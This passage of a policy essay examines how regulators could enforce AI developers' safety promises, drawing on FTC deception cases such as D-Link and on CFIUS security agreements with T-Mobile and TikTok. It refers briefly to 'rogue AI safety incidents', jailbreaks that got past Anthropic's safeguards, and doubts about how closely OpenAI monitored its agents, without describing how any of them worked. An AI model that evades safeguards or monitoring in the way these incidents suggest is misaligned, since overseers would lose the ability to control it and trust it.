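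OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On the day the subpoenas went out, state attorneys general sued the company under consumer-protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. The same legal theory is therefore already before a court, although that case concerns harm to the chatbot's users, not break-ins or jailbreaks.

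On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors the same day. It had told them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected to keep getting more than its share of government attention. Curi thinks the demand appears to confirm that expectation. But OpenAI got a subpoena of the same length, and the FTC plans to send demands to more organisations, both of which count a little against that reading.

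Since then, the agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. An investigation that began in the summer could easily run well into 2027.

If a case does come, the companies' natural defence is that their claims were too vague to be false. Courts don't usually treat a company's general praise of its own product as deceptive, because reasonable customers don't rely on it. "We take safety seriously" is close to such praise, and "robust safeguards" may be too. Anthropic can also argue that it has publicly said no model can be made fully jailbreak-proof, so a customer who read its announcements had some warning.

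The defence works well against a complaint that a safeguard failed, but less well when a company knew of facts that no reasonable customer would expect after reading its advertising. In 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, a maker of internet routers and cameras, alleging that it advertised "advanced network security" while some of its cameras had a built-in login with the username "guest" and the password "guest". "Advanced" is vague, but such a login is hard to reconcile with any meaning of the word. The judge dismissed the claim that D-Link's security was unfair, because the FTC hadn't identified consumers who were harmed, but let part of the deception case continue. D-Link settled two years later.

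Most cases would therefore depend on internal records. If OpenAI publicly said it monitored agents closely while its staff thought the monitoring was poor, a judge could find the public statements misleading without deciding how much monitoring is enough.

The September accord may give the FTC more material for enforcement. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that set the companies' deadlines. A company that announces its auditor and its plans for technical controls this month will be making public statements that Ferguson's staff can later check. That could make the announcements more honest, but also shorter and vaguer, since the companies' lawyers know the FTC will read them.

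### Security agreements with foreign buyers

Companies that go before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) want its clearance for a purchase. When a foreign buyer's purchase of an American business might threaten national security, the committee can offer to clear it on conditions. A buyer that refuses must abandon the purchase or risk having the president block it. In 2025, buyers abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions they wouldn't accept.

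A buyer that agrees to the conditions gets clearance and some assurance that the government won't reopen the deal. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes the 2025 conditions as "specific and verifiable actions", such as separating computer networks, keeping certain facilities and equipment in the United States, or appointing a government-approved security officer. Companies may also have to report suspected breaches, let officials inspect their records, and pay for outside monitors and auditors, with rules on the auditors' conflicts of interest.

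If a company breaks its agreement, CFIUS can fine it, negotiate a plan to repair the damage, or go to court. In some circumstances it can also withdraw the clearance and review the deal again, which could force the buyer to sell. CFIUS publishes a list of its fines since 2018, usually without the companies' names. Some of those fines are listed below.

| Year | What went wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
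| 2018 | A company repeatedly failed to set up required security policies and report adequately | $1 million |
| 2023 | A company twice left a required notice of its foreign ownership off its website | $990,000 |
| 2023 | A foreign buyer missed the deadline for selling its stake | $200,000 |
| 2024 | Majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, leaving nobody to oversee compliance | $8.5 million |
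| 2024 | Several parties failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | $18 million, partly waivable |
| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly | $60 million |

Unlike T-Mobile's, most of these breaches involved requirements specific enough to meet the standard in LabMD. A court can check whether a notice is on a website or whether a buyer sold its stake by the deadline.

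### T-Mobile's $60 million

T-Mobile US, whose largest owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom, signed a security agreement in 2018 to merge with its rival Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile had failed to take "appropriate measures" to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also found that the company had been slow to report some incidents, which delayed the committee's investigation, and that the breaches had harmed national security.

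T-Mobile's account was less alarming. Total Telecom's *T-Mobile fined $60m over data security violations* reports that the company said technical problems while it was combining its systems with Sprint's had affected a small number of law-enforcement requests for information. The data went to the wrong agency but never left the law-enforcement community, and T-Mobile said there had been no data breach. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because a request that revealed whom investigators were watching could do real damage if it went to the wrong police force, even if no criminal saw it.

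"Appropriate measures" sounds much like "reasonably designed". The agreement isn't public, so its wording may be much more precise than CFIUS's summary. But CFIUS didn't have to persuade a judge that T-Mobile's measures were inappropriate. It sent the company a notice of penalty in 2023, and they resolved the matter in 2024.

T-Mobile could have refused to pay and made the government sue, but it may have thought it would lose. Unlike LabMD by then, it also had a business to run and would probably need officials' approval for other things. The $60 million fine was less than a tenth of 1% of its annual revenue, so paying may well have been cheaper than a long dispute with officials it would have to deal with for years.

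The $60 million fine against T-Mobile was the largest in CFIUS's history and makes up about two-thirds of the $91 million in fines on the committee's list. BNN Bloomberg's *US watchdog Cfius discloses $60 million fine against T-Mobile* (2024) notes that CFIUS also broke with past practice by naming the company. Because T-Mobile is so large, the publicity may have hurt it more than the fine did.

### TikTok and the promise officials couldn't check

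CFIUS's powers are of little use if it can't tell whether a company has broken its promises. That was the main difficulty with TikTok, the video app then controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance.

After President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in 2020, the company spent about two years negotiating with the committee over terms that would let it keep the app. Under its roughly 90-page draft agreement of August 2022, a separate American subsidiary would have held US users' data, the software company Oracle would have inspected TikTok's source code, and the government could have shut the app down in the United States for certain breaches. As written, these terms were far stronger than anything an AI developer has promised the US government.

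Officials rejected the proposal. In 2024 court papers, the Justice Department said the government lacked the resources and technical ability to monitor compliance. TikTok's source code had about two billion lines, and Oracle estimated that a review would take three years, during which ByteDance's engineers would keep changing the code. The government did not trust ByteDance, and the proposal would have required it to do so for much of what it couldn't see.

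TikTok replied that it had spent more than $2 billion on these protections, and complained that officials had stopped negotiating seriously without explaining what was wrong with the draft. That complaint is fair if better terms could have resolved the government's doubts, but an extra clause or a bigger fine would not have reduced the amount of code. Congress passed a law in April 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

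AI developers' safeguards are in one respect easier to check than TikTok's promises, because outside testers can try to break them without reading any code. Promises about a company's internal practices, such as how closely it monitors an unreleased model, seem closer to TikTok's in how hard they are to check.

### Fewer inspections, and a preference for promises that end

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, during which they interviewed staff, inspected records and checked who could access protected systems. At that rate, if each visit covered one agreement and the agencies visited them in rotation, each agreement would get a visit about once every six years.

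The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) made roughly half as many visits in 2025 as in 2024, when it made 79, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm also found no fines for 2025, after four in 2024 worth nearly $88 million. The 2025 visits did turn up breaches, so the lack of fines doesn't mean that every company complied. The breaches may have been minor, and three gaps in government funding disrupted the committee's work that year. The change of administration may also have mattered.

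New agreements have also become rarer. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* shows that CFIUS attached security conditions to about 15% of the deals it reviewed in 2023, 8% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025, so most of the decline came before President Trump returned to office. In February 2025 the administration said it wanted to stop using open-ended agreements and rely on "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 annual report*.

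The administration's investment policy told officials to avoid open-ended promises, which is a sensible change for many deals. A company can finish moving a database to Virginia by June and prove that it has done so. But the change suits AI safeguards badly, because new jailbreaks keep appearing and a developer has to keep looking for them. The administration's June 2026 deal with Anthropic is the sort of open-ended promise that the policy warned against.

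### What a looser promise costs the company

CFIUS can oversee a company for decades, while a judge in a contempt case decides once, based on the order and the evidence. CFIUS can ask questions, send inspectors and explain what it meant by "appropriate", then fine the company only if it still doesn't comply. A vague term is less dangerous when officials can clarify it before punishing anyone, and it also lets them respond to threats that nobody foresaw when the agreement was written.

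But the company then depends on how officials use their discretion. When CFIUS finds a breach, it sometimes sends a letter instead of imposing a fine. One company got such a letter after failing to keep protected information on a separate network, and another after failing to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. The second case seems similar to T-Mobile's. CFIUS says it usually reserves letters for accidental first offences that did no harm, and gives credit to companies that report themselves promptly. Those distinctions are reasonable, and T-Mobile's late reports probably counted against it. Outsiders can't check whether CFIUS applies these distinctions consistently, because it normally publishes only a sentence or two about each case and doesn't name the company.

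This also makes the next case hard to predict. LabMD's lawyers could predict from earlier decisions what a court was likely to do, but a company that signs a security agreement today has only nine short summaries to learn from. The record of 2024 and 2025 also suggests its chance of a fine depends partly on who is in office.

Companies do have some protection. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and given it a chance to reply. The judges didn't question the president's decision to block the deal, so Ralls won a fairer procedure with no guarantee of a different result.

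In June, by its own account, Anthropic got only verbal evidence of the jailbreak before the ban took effect. Its promises to the Commerce Department are at least as loose as the public version of T-Mobile's, and they name no monitor or fine. Officials could send Anthropic a warning letter, as CFIUS might, but the Commerce Department has published no guidelines on which failures would lead to a letter and which to another ban.
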